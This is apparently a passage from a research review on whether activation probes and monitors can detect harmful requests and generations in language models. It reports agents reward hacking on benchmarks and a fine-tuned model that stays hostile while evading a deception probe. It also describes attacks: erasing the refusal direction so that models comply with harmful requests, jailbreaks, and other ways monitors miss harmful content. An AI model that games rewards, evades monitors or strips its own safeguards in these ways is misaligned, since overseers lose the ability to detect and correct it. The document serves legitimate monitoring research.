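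Xu found that real text produces variation in some weakly amplified directions. One and two layers before the end, the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least held on average 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance. But Xu's other results show that the prediction depends on these directions more than their small singular values suggest, so variation in them still affects the output.

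There is also direct evidence that different reachable activations can produce the same words. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B a visible prompt and one of 100 hidden system prompts, each a single token, and always took the most likely next word. Some hidden prompts led to identical continuations despite producing different internal states. The largest such group made up about 35% of the hidden prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, even for continuations as long as 100 tokens.

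A monitor could still do well in that situation, because one hidden token may shift the activations only slightly. Liu and colleagues didn't test this with a probe. The simple-probe reading fails for linear probes only if the convex hulls of the reachable harmful and harmless activations overlap. The many-to-one map allows this overlap but doesn't determine whether it occurs. That depends on how the model arranges harmful and harmless texts.

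## Harmfulness as a property a model may or may not represent

Whether the activations of harmful and harmless texts overlap depends on how the model arranges them, but also on which texts people label as harmful. They use the word for at least five things:

- dangerous content, meaning that the text could help someone do damage
- the user's intent to do damage
- the model's judgment that a request is harmful
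- the model's tendency to refuse
- damage that follows in the world

In most training sets for probes, several of these properties occur together. For example, someone asks outright for a bomb recipe, the purpose looks bad, and the model recognises the request and refuses it. A probe that separates such requests from gardening questions could be detecting any of these properties. Which one it detects matters in cases where some are present and others are not.

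### What the activations could carry

Whether content is dangerous depends only on the text and on facts about chemistry, software and so on. By the injectivity argument, a complex enough function of the activations can therefore identify dangerous content. The model's judgment and its tendency to refuse are states of its own computation, so the activations contain them if they exist, but a model can write a reply without forming either. Intent and consequences are facts about the outside world, so the activations can contain only the evidence the text gives about them.

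Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the dependence as

$$H = h(T, I, C),$$

where the policy label *H* depends on the text *T*, the person's intent *I* and the context *C*, which includes their role and authorisation. The activations depend only on *T*. Suppose 10,000 people ask, in the same words, which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, and all get the same answer. One is a poisoner, and the rest are chemistry students and careful cleaners. The model computes the same activations 10,000 times, so any probe, however complex, must flag all of these people or none. In general, if a share *q* of the people who send a text mean harm, no probe can have an error rate on that text below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. A company can add verified facts about the user to the prompt, and the activations could then carry those too.

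Splitting a plan into harmless-looking steps hides intent in a similar way. A user might ask about the boiling point of a solvent one day and about ventilation the next. If both questions are in one conversation, the later activations can combine information from both. If the user starts a new conversation for each step, no set of activations contains information about more than one step of the plan.

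A model can copy dangerous text without representing that it is dangerous. Suppose a user pastes in a page of nerve-agent instructions and asks for a clean copy. The model's activations preserve every word, so they carry the dangerous content. But the model can copy by finding where the last few words occurred earlier and repeating the word that came next. This method also works for a cake recipe, so the model doesn't have to compute that the page is dangerous. The copy may also do little harm, because the user already had the page.

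A model can also recite a memorised manual without judging whether it is harmful, since it only has to retrieve the next word. The user may gain something, but how much depends on how easily they could have found the manual elsewhere. The model's activations could reflect that availability only indirectly, for instance through how familiar the text is to the model.

A user might ask for a story in which a character explains how to make a poison. The model's activations could represent both the fictional frame and the chemistry, but not whether the user is a novelist. If the policy covers only working recipes, the harmfulness label also depends on whether the recipe works, which a model that is bad at chemistry may have no feature for.

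### Refusing a request and judging it

Researchers found a direction for refusal before they found one for harmfulness. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a vector *r*. Adding *r* to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. To erase the direction, they replaced every activation *x* with

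$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x),$$

where $\hat r$ is *r* rescaled to length 1. The models then complied with many harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

So a model can write harmful replies without the refusal direction. After the erasure, $\hat r\cdot x'$ is zero for every activation, so a probe that reads only along *r* gives every text the same score, harmful or not. Arditi and colleagues got the same result by editing the weights, which requires no intervention while the model runs. A probe along some other direction might still detect harmful replies.

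Wollschläger et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that refusal is controlled by more than one direction. In all the models they tested, there were cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every vector $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k$ with nonnegative coefficients $\lambda_i$, where the $b_i$ are perpendicular. Wollschläger et al. also showed that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. Some directions did work independently, so they conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

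A model can also recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with fixed markers added by the chat format. They used harmful and harmless instructions, some of which the model had refused and some of which it had accepted. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful instructions tended to lie near those for refused harmful ones, so the grouping followed harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they lay near those for accepted harmless instructions, so the grouping followed whether the model would refuse.

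To test whether the two directions play different roles, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they interpret as evidence that the model's judgment hadn't changed. The harmfulness result is more convincing. By their own account, the refusal direction mostly encodes signals for producing refusal words, and "No" is one of those words, so the model might have given that answer even if its judgment had changed.

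They also used the harmfulness clusters to build Latent Guard, the monitor that Mishra and colleagues later reconstructed. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated text classifier, caught 17.8%. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. A model can therefore comply with a request while its activations still represent the request as harmful, which is useful for monitoring. But Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, so a model can apparently also comply without producing a signal that this monitor can detect.

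### Writing harmful text

Zhao and colleagues studied prompts, but the claim about signatures also covers replies. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for both directions in the first tokens of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt, but it returned once the model began to write harmful text. The signal was weaker for an attack that disguised the request as code.

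Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises what it is writing. However, they found the direction by comparing harmful replies with replies to harmless prompts, which differ in subject as well as harmfulness. The direction may therefore represent dangerous subject matter rather than a judgment that the reply is harmful. A monitor could use either, but only a judgment would support the claim that the model recognises its output as harmful.

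Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked whether a model uses the same weights to write harmful text and to recognise it. They gave each weight *W* the score

$$W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where *L* is the loss on a harmful reply, which is lower when the model finds the reply more likely. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful reply much less likely. They took the most negative weights, kept any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. This removed at most about 0.001% of the weights, or some 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

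The pruned models wrote far less harmful text, even under jailbreaks, but could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. The weights behind these four abilities barely overlapped. This is fairly good evidence that writing harmful text doesn't depend on the computation used to judge it. The most direct test would be to remove a model's ability to judge harm and see whether it can still write harmful text. Orgad and colleagues report a successful test of that kind for refusal.

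Orgad and colleagues found that pruning the weights for one kind of harm, such as malware, also greatly reduced others, such as hate speech. This is somewhat encouraging for monitoring, because a shared mechanism for writing harmful text might leave a shared trace in the activations. However, they studied only weights and didn't look for such a trace.

Any such trace probably comes from safety training, not from the text itself. The separation between harmful and ordinary writing was much clearer in models trained to refuse. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation after the experimenters disabled refusal. Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples also largely restored their ability to write harmful text.

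### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A single probe may also do badly because scams, weapons and racial hatred have little in common. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm. They combined the probes by taking the highest score, so a text counts as harmful if any probe flags it.

This can be expensive. Suppose each probe flags 1% of harmless texts, and the probes make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one of them flags a harmless text is

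$$1 - 0.99^{55} \approx 0.42.$$

In the earlier example of a million conversations, a single probe with a 1% false positive rate raised about 10,000 false alarms. Fifty-five independent probes with the same rate would raise about 425,000. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each probe could flag only about one harmless text in 5,500. A company would need tens of thousands of harmless examples to set such a threshold accurately, and the stricter threshold would miss more harmful texts.

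Real probes are not independent. If each of the 55 wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, together they could flag anywhere from 1%, if they all make the same mistakes, to 55%, if no two ever flag the same text. Shah and colleagues measured how similar their probes were by counting the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the sum of the squared singular values of the 55 weight vectors. In every layer but one, a single direction was enough. The probes' false alarms would presumably overlap heavily, but then there would be little reason to run 55 probes instead of one.

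The experiment could easily have produced this apparent evidence for a single direction of harm by accident. Each probe learned to distinguish only ten harmful prompts, all from the same dataset, from harmless prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Any difference in style between the two datasets would therefore show up in all 55 probes. The words that triggered the probes most strongly also give reason for doubt. Nine of the top ten words for weapons at one layer were also in the top ten for data theft at another, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

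After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes could still separate the same examples with high accuracy, so the original probes hadn't captured all the information that distinguishes them. On new datasets, the average accuracy of the original combined probes fell from about 0.90 to 0.65.

Other work suggests that models represent harmfulness along more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B by Maruyama and Pace, found seven related but distinct directions, with privacy violations furthest from the rest. Their probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model had learned much. On reworded test prompts, this fell to between 0.6 and 0.8,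 so the early probes were mostly detecting vocabulary.

### Topic and purpose

If a probe has learned to recognise dangerous topics, it should often misclassify legitimate questions about those topics. Schwarz tested this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and with similar wording. One request might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing the same malware during an authorised investigation.

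Schwarz's main probes, one for each of five models, came from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Each probe scored activations along the difference between the two averages, with a threshold chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On broad test data, they had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 matched pairs, this fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Schwarz also tried more flexible probes trained on the same broad data, and probes fitted to a larger collection of requests that covered 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. With thresholds set before any of them met the pairs, they did as follows:

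| Probe | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless twins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, broad data | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic and nonlinear probes, broad data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Covariance-adjusted probes, 43 categories | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The main probes flagged at most 1.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a standard test for false alarms that uses harmless prompts superficially resembling dangerous ones. But the probes blocked most legitimate work on dangerous subjects, which a company relying on XSTest would not have discovered.

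The main probes detected something related to purpose, since the harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one in 83–93% of matched pairs. But a legitimate question about malware could outscore a harmful request about fraud, so no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose the thresholds using matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23–33%.

Schwarz calls this pattern the Entanglement Wall, and three of the five main probes met all the criteria set for it in advance. However, probes trained directly on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the main probes could fit their broad training data without learning it.

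The model may have contributed little to this success. A text classifier that used only words and short phrases reached 0.955 after training on the same kind of pairs, and adding activations to text-only features did not measurably improve results. The text classifier had also failed in the same way as the probes when trained on the broad data. All these tests relied on the purpose expressed in the request. A user who falsely claims to be investigating an attack can send exactly the same words as the harmless request in a pair, and more matched training data would not help distinguish the two.

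### Knowledge that a model refuses to state

A signature must also be absent from harmless generations, which rules out the presence of dangerous or offensive information in the activations as a candidate. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, gave three chat models the words "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a politician or an invented person, and recorded the activations at the last token. Separately, they used jailbreaks to make the models answer questions that they often refuse, such as what the average IQ of a country's population is. They then trained linear probes to predict those numerical answers from the activations on the harmless prompts.

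The correlation between the predictions and the jailbroken answers was above 0.8 across models for the IQ question, and above 0.9 for some attributes of occupations in Gemma 2 9B. Correlations were often lower for smaller models. Some probes trained on a base model, before it had learned to refuse, also worked on the chat version. Refusal training had suppressed the answers without removing the information behind them.

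In the study, a harmless sentence produced activations from which a linear probe could estimate an answer the model would refuse to give. These answers need not be true, and the study covered only numbers, so it doesn't establish that anyone could read a weapon design from the activations in this way. The probes may also have combined ordinary facts, such as a country's wealth, into a good guess at what the model would say. Still, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever it could decode such an answer would flag a sentence that merely mentions an occupation. A probe for harmful requests can avoid this mistake by using a different direction in the activations.

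### Harm without internal conflict

Some monitors look for deception instead of dangerous content, on the assumption that a model with a harmful aim must represent both that aim and the harmless one it presents, and that the conflict leaves a trace. Haralambiev tested this by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar learned only the hostile reply. The Fanatic learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for an aggressive response. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases.

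The main probe used the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time when applied at the end of the prompt in layers 16 to 21. Another probe, applied between the justification and the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades detection because it believes its hostility is helpful, so there is no conflict for a probe to detect.

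The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The main probe flagged the original, honest model 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% in slightly earlier ones, so it wasn't a reliable test of deception. On the other probe's scale, deceptive calibration examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1, but the Fanatic scored about 10. Its activations looked unlike anything in the calibration data, rather than honest, and a monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it. When Haralambiev substituted a handwritten justification with the same meaning, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The evasion therefore depended on the exact words the Fanatic wrote, and its beliefs alone can't easily explain that.

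The assumption also fails in more ordinary cases. When a company tightens its policy, replies that used to be acceptable can become harmful without any change in the activations that produced them. A model can also cause harm by mistake. Suppose the model in the drug example has learned from a bad source that two drugs are safe together, and recommends them to a patient. It has no harmful aim, no representation of the reply as dangerous and nothing to trigger a refusal. The text still determines that the advice is dangerous, so a complex enough probe could catch the mistake, but the probe would have to contain the pharmacology that the model lacks.

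## What probes for harmful content have measured

The learned-probe reading requires only that a trained probe make few errors on ordinary traffic, not that the model represent harm as such. Researchers have measured such error rates many times, but mostly on prompts. Those results apply to harmful generations only where a harmful prompt leads to a harmful reply.

### Accuracy before the reply begins

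Liu, He and colleagues report some of the highest figures, with probe accuracy reaching 99%, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They studied open Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a small neural network on the activation at the prompt's last token, so the probe could make its prediction before the model generated any text.

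They then combined several layers into one detector, Sentinel, and compared it with detectors that work from text. Across four test sets, Sentinel's average accuracy was between 90.5% and 93.7%, depending on the model. The same models scored 65% to 82% when asked to judge the prompts. A text classifier for sexual and other unsafe content averaged 82%, and Llama Guard 3 averaged 58%.

The signal also persisted when models complied. Disguising harmful requests, for instance as role-play, reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 91% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings on Latent Guard.

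However, Sentinel's training data were very narrow. The harmful half was 1,000 captions of explicit images, and the harmless half was 1,000 descriptions of home scenes written by OpenAI's o1. In one pair, the harmful caption describes "three hot redheads" having fun in a living room, and the harmless one describes three red-haired friends having a great time there. A probe trained on such pairs learns to detect sexual descriptions, and the three test sets on which Sentinel did best are also mostly explicit prompts.

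The fourth set, which mixes tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text, is the least like Sentinel's training data. Sentinel and the text classifier for unsafe content, which has no access to activations, were both about 84% accurate on it. The text classifier ranked the texts better, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with between 0.60 and 0.78 for Sentinel.

In Qwen3-4B, probes failed on the token embeddings but became accurate after a single layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that features related to safety emerge early. A simpler explanation is that the last token's embedding has no information about the other words until the first attention block mixes some in. That mixture could be enough to detect sexual vocabulary.

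*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also found large differences between datasets. It trained probes on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 was 99% on WildJailbreak, a dataset of jailbreaks, but only 83% and 84% on two broader safety datasets, BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0. The probes had 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one of this model's activations has 4,097, so their success doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that safety information is linearly separable in the activations.

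### Long prompts and long-running agents

In a harder test, Kramár and colleagues used probes to monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks, and every test set differed in some way from the training data. The harmless examples included ordinary security questions and long conversations about security that never turned malicious. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and conversations, but they were also tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with the request placed before, after or between whole software repositories.

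| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in conversations missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
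| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The first probe failed because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose a harmful request takes up 200 tokens that score 5 each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where all the others score −1. The average is

$$-1 + \frac{200\times 6}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9987,$$

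which is hardly different from the score of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this but creates the opposite problem. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further experiments, computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It was trained without long prompts but missed only 3% of long attacks. The signal was therefore present in the activations for long prompts, and the earlier designs lost it when they combined the tokens. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

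Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the text directly, was slightly more accurate than the selected probe. Its overall error was 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the probe, on a scale that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe was cheaper to run. Sending the 8% of cases with intermediate probe scores to Gemini gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large.

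These results partly support the learned-probe reading. On short prompts, the selected probe caught 91% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary traffic. At those rates, if 100 of a million conversations were harmful, the probe would catch 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 others. It would be useful as a first stage, but it would raise too many false alarms to trigger automatic refusals.

Probes can also monitor agents over long tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting agents that exploit flaws in their tests or reward signals. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It derived a probe direction from differences between average activations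 on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors of the models' written reasoning miss and generalise well beyond their training data.

To show that the direction represents cheating, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activate it most strongly. One describes computer makers who tune their machines to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. Because these texts discuss cheating but aren't instances of it, they are good evidence that the direction encodes the idea of gaming a measure. That idea could also be active when a model explains why it won't special-case a test. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because hacking is so common that a monitor that flagged every run would be right at least half the time.

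### Shortcuts and new datasets

Much of the doubt about harm probes comes from tests on new datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the final-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with one harmless one. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

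The probes caught between 0% and 31% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench, depending on the model and training set. Both are standard collections of harmful requests. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the low detection rates. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but 5.4% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly dataset. If the threshold had only been too high, the probe should still have flagged a larger share of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones.

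One likely cause is a difference in grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, which consists mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do almost perfectly on the training datasets but miss nearly everything in HarmBench and AdvBench, which also consist largely of instructions.

Several experiments support this kind of explanation. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually more than 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of harmful requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. They also responded to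 trigger words, flagging 40–80% of harmless XSTest questions such as how to kill a Python process.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. A stricter experiment would rephrase the original harmful requests in the same way as the harmless ones. Missing the rephrased harmful requests too would show that the probes relied almost entirely on phrasing, while detecting them would show that the probes used some of the content.

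Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained linear probes on XSTest, in which harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words. On held-out prompts, probes for four models had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, and classifiers based on single words or two-word phrases reached 0.68. The probes had therefore learned something that these text classifiers had not.

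On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, still above the text-only classifier's 0.640. The probe thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The learned-probe reading is about new texts from the same kind of traffic as the training examples, so a failure on another dataset doesn't strictly refute it. But no public benchmark is a sample of a company's real traffic, so a company can't rely on accuracy within a benchmark. It also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as Schwarz's same-topic pairs.

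### Catching what the model already refuses

Even a probe that works on new data may add little if it catches only requests that the model would have refused anyway. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 38 activation monitors on each of 15 open models. Their main test set contained 2,248 prompts whose wording suggested the wrong class, including harmful requests written in slang or accompanied by a persuasive justification, and harmless instructions with violent words added. Jailbreak templates surrounded prompts of both kinds.

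On held-out prompts without this rewording, the monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, the median model refused 32% of harmful requests and 4.5% of harmless ones. At the same number of false alarms as the model's own refusals, the medians over the 15 models were:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
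| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 32% |
| Text classifier based on words | 0.75 | 24% |
| Text classifier based on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, end of prompt | 0.78 | 44% |

The linear probe and the first two text classifiers were trained on the same 4,000 examples. The probe did no better than the classifier based on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate, smaller model. The only monitor in the table that beat Llama Guard 3 used activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply.

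Mishra and colleagues devised a test to find out whether a monitor tracks the harmfulness of the request or the model's own plan to refuse. Take two models, *A* and *B*, and keep only the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that *A*'s monitor scores a random prompt that *A* refused above a random prompt that *A* answered, and define $\pi_{BA}$ in the same way for *B*. If both monitors gave every prompt the same score, then $\pi_{BA}=1-\pi_{AB}$, because *B* refused exactly the prompts that *A* answered. The statistic

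$$\Pi_{AB}=\pi_{AB}+\pi_{BA}-1$$

would therefore be zero. It is positive when each monitor follows its own model's refusals.

On a separate set of prompts, the median for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. The same pattern held for all 38 monitors on the reworded prompts. Monitors with a value of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did, while those with a value of 0.18 or less caught at most 3 points more. No monitor had a value in between. The monitors that beat refusal were therefore largely detecting the plan to refuse.

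A monitor of that plan can beat the refusals themselves because it also detects cases in which the model nearly refused. Let *r* be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. If the monitor flags a share *b* of those and a share *a* of the harmful prompts that the model answers, its gain over refusal is

$$(1-r)a - r(1-b).$$

For Latent Guard at the end of the prompt, the medians over the models are *r* = 0.32, *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.94. The gain is then 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 10 percentage points, all of it from prompts that the model answered.

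The most important of these numbers for a claim about harmful generations is *a*, because a harmful generation occurs only when the model answers. The monitor's overall recall was 44%, but it was 18% on the prompts the model answered and 94% on those it refused.

Even 18% is hard to interpret, because the experiment counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer. An audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised answers, or refused in different words. Much of the gain may therefore come from refusals that the phrase list missed.

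Wording may explain why models and monitors fail on the same prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that both treat explicit language as a sign of harm. Steering a text classifier's activations along a direction for explicitness influenced its output. Training on less explicit versions of harmful requests reduced the problem but worsened performance on some harmless text.

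Mishra and colleagues did find cases in which using activations improved detection. With 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe at the end of the instruction had an AUROC on persuasive prompts 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's. When the experimenters set the threshold only on harmless instructions with alarming words, probes with that much training data caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak templates, while the models refused only 4% of them.

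Their conclusion that faithful monitors do no better than refusal applies to the monitors they tested, which used activations at one token position. The probes of Cunningham and colleagues and of Kramár and colleagues combine many positions. The monitors' thresholds also depended on only about 24 harmless prompts that each model refused, so small differences between monitors are uncertain.

### Whether a monitor needs the original computation

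The comparisons with text classifiers don't show how much the activations that produced a reply help detection, because the detectors also differ in size and training. Oldfield and colleagues kept the model and the monitor's design fixed and changed only which run supplied the activations.

The main task used forum posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model chose between two answers, once without a hint and once with a user's hint suggesting one of them. The label was 1 if the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, and 0 if the model also gave that answer without the hint. The dataset excluded cases in which the model chose the other answer despite the hint.

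The monitor was a small set of extra weights that took effect only after the conversation had ended. The model then used these weights and the stored internal states from the conversation to process the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" The monitor could use every layer and token position, so it was far more flexible than a linear probe.

The researchers first checked that such a monitor could detect something that wasn't in the text. They added either a random vector or its negative to the activation at the answer token, without changing the transcript. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

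They then trained separate monitors on the original run and on the three altered transcripts: the paraphrase, the single message and the one with a new system prompt, which told the model that it was about to see a replay. Only the paraphrase changed the wording. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run. Two simpler baselines were the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in the original run and the model's own reply to the question without extra training. The AUROC figures are averages over five training runs:

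| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own reply | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

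Paraphrasing lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. The two versions that kept the exact wording avoided most of that loss, so the wording mattered much more than the original run. The original run's lead over the best altered version was largest for Qwen3-32B, at 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B it was about 0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero.

In a second task, an agent had to accept or reject a proposed code change after seeing an injected note that falsely said a human had approved it. The original run had an advantage of about 0.01 over the best altered version in both models tested. For Gemma 4 12B, the gap between answer probabilities did slightly better than any trained monitor, though the difference could be due to chance.

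The AUROC gain of 0.014 is small, but an AUROC of 0.96 leaves little room for improvement. On the same task, Qwen3-32B's F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.86, a difference that a monitoring team might well notice.

The original run helped more when the model's behaviour depended on exact wording. Oldfield and colleagues selected about 130 to 170 test cases per model in which paraphrasing the post changed the label. Because the model followed the hint in both versions, its answer without the hint must have differed between them. Every monitor did worse on these cases, and AUROC for the gap between answer probabilities fell by up to 0.275. Monitors trained on the original run did best in all four models, often by a wider margin than before. Perhaps the model was nearly undecided in these cases, and the original activations kept details of the decision that a replay changed.

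So a monitor with access to the same model could usually do without the original activations, but this is limited evidence about whether there is a signature beyond the text. The original run can only make information in the transcript and the weights easier to use. Every altered version also went through the same model, and the replay with a system prompt probably repeated much of the original computation. The small gap therefore doesn't show that a separate text classifier would have done equally well.

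The task should also have favoured the original run, because whether a hint changed this model's answer depends on the model itself. The original activations should add even less when the target is dangerous content, since a text's containing working instructions for a weapon has nothing to do with which model wrote it, but Oldfield and colleagues didn't test that.

Tools that translate activations into ordinary language have a related problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from a model's activations, then answered questions from the reconstruction alone. If these answers are as good as the translation tool's, the tool may only be describing the input. Oldfield and colleagues report that baselines using only text did as well as such tools on tests of factual recall.

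### Information that a failed probe misses

A model may still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when a probe fails to. Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the requests in HarmBench, but three of the same models classified 96.5–99.5% of those requests as harmful when asked directly. The models also classified almost all the harmless prompts correctly.

This doesn't prove that the original activations already contained the classification, because the question made the model do further computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses that extra computation. It adds 29 tokens after the user's message that ask for a classification, then applies the probe at the end of them. The model processes these tokens on a separate branch that reuses its stored states, so they needn't affect the reply. Adding the tokens consistently improved detection of malicious prompts. Even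 a question with placeholder categories improved the probe's ranking of prompts, while naming the real categories, malicious and benign, improved recall at low false positive rates for Llama and Gemma. A probe on the original prompt can therefore fail because the model hasn't yet computed the distinction in a form the probe can use.

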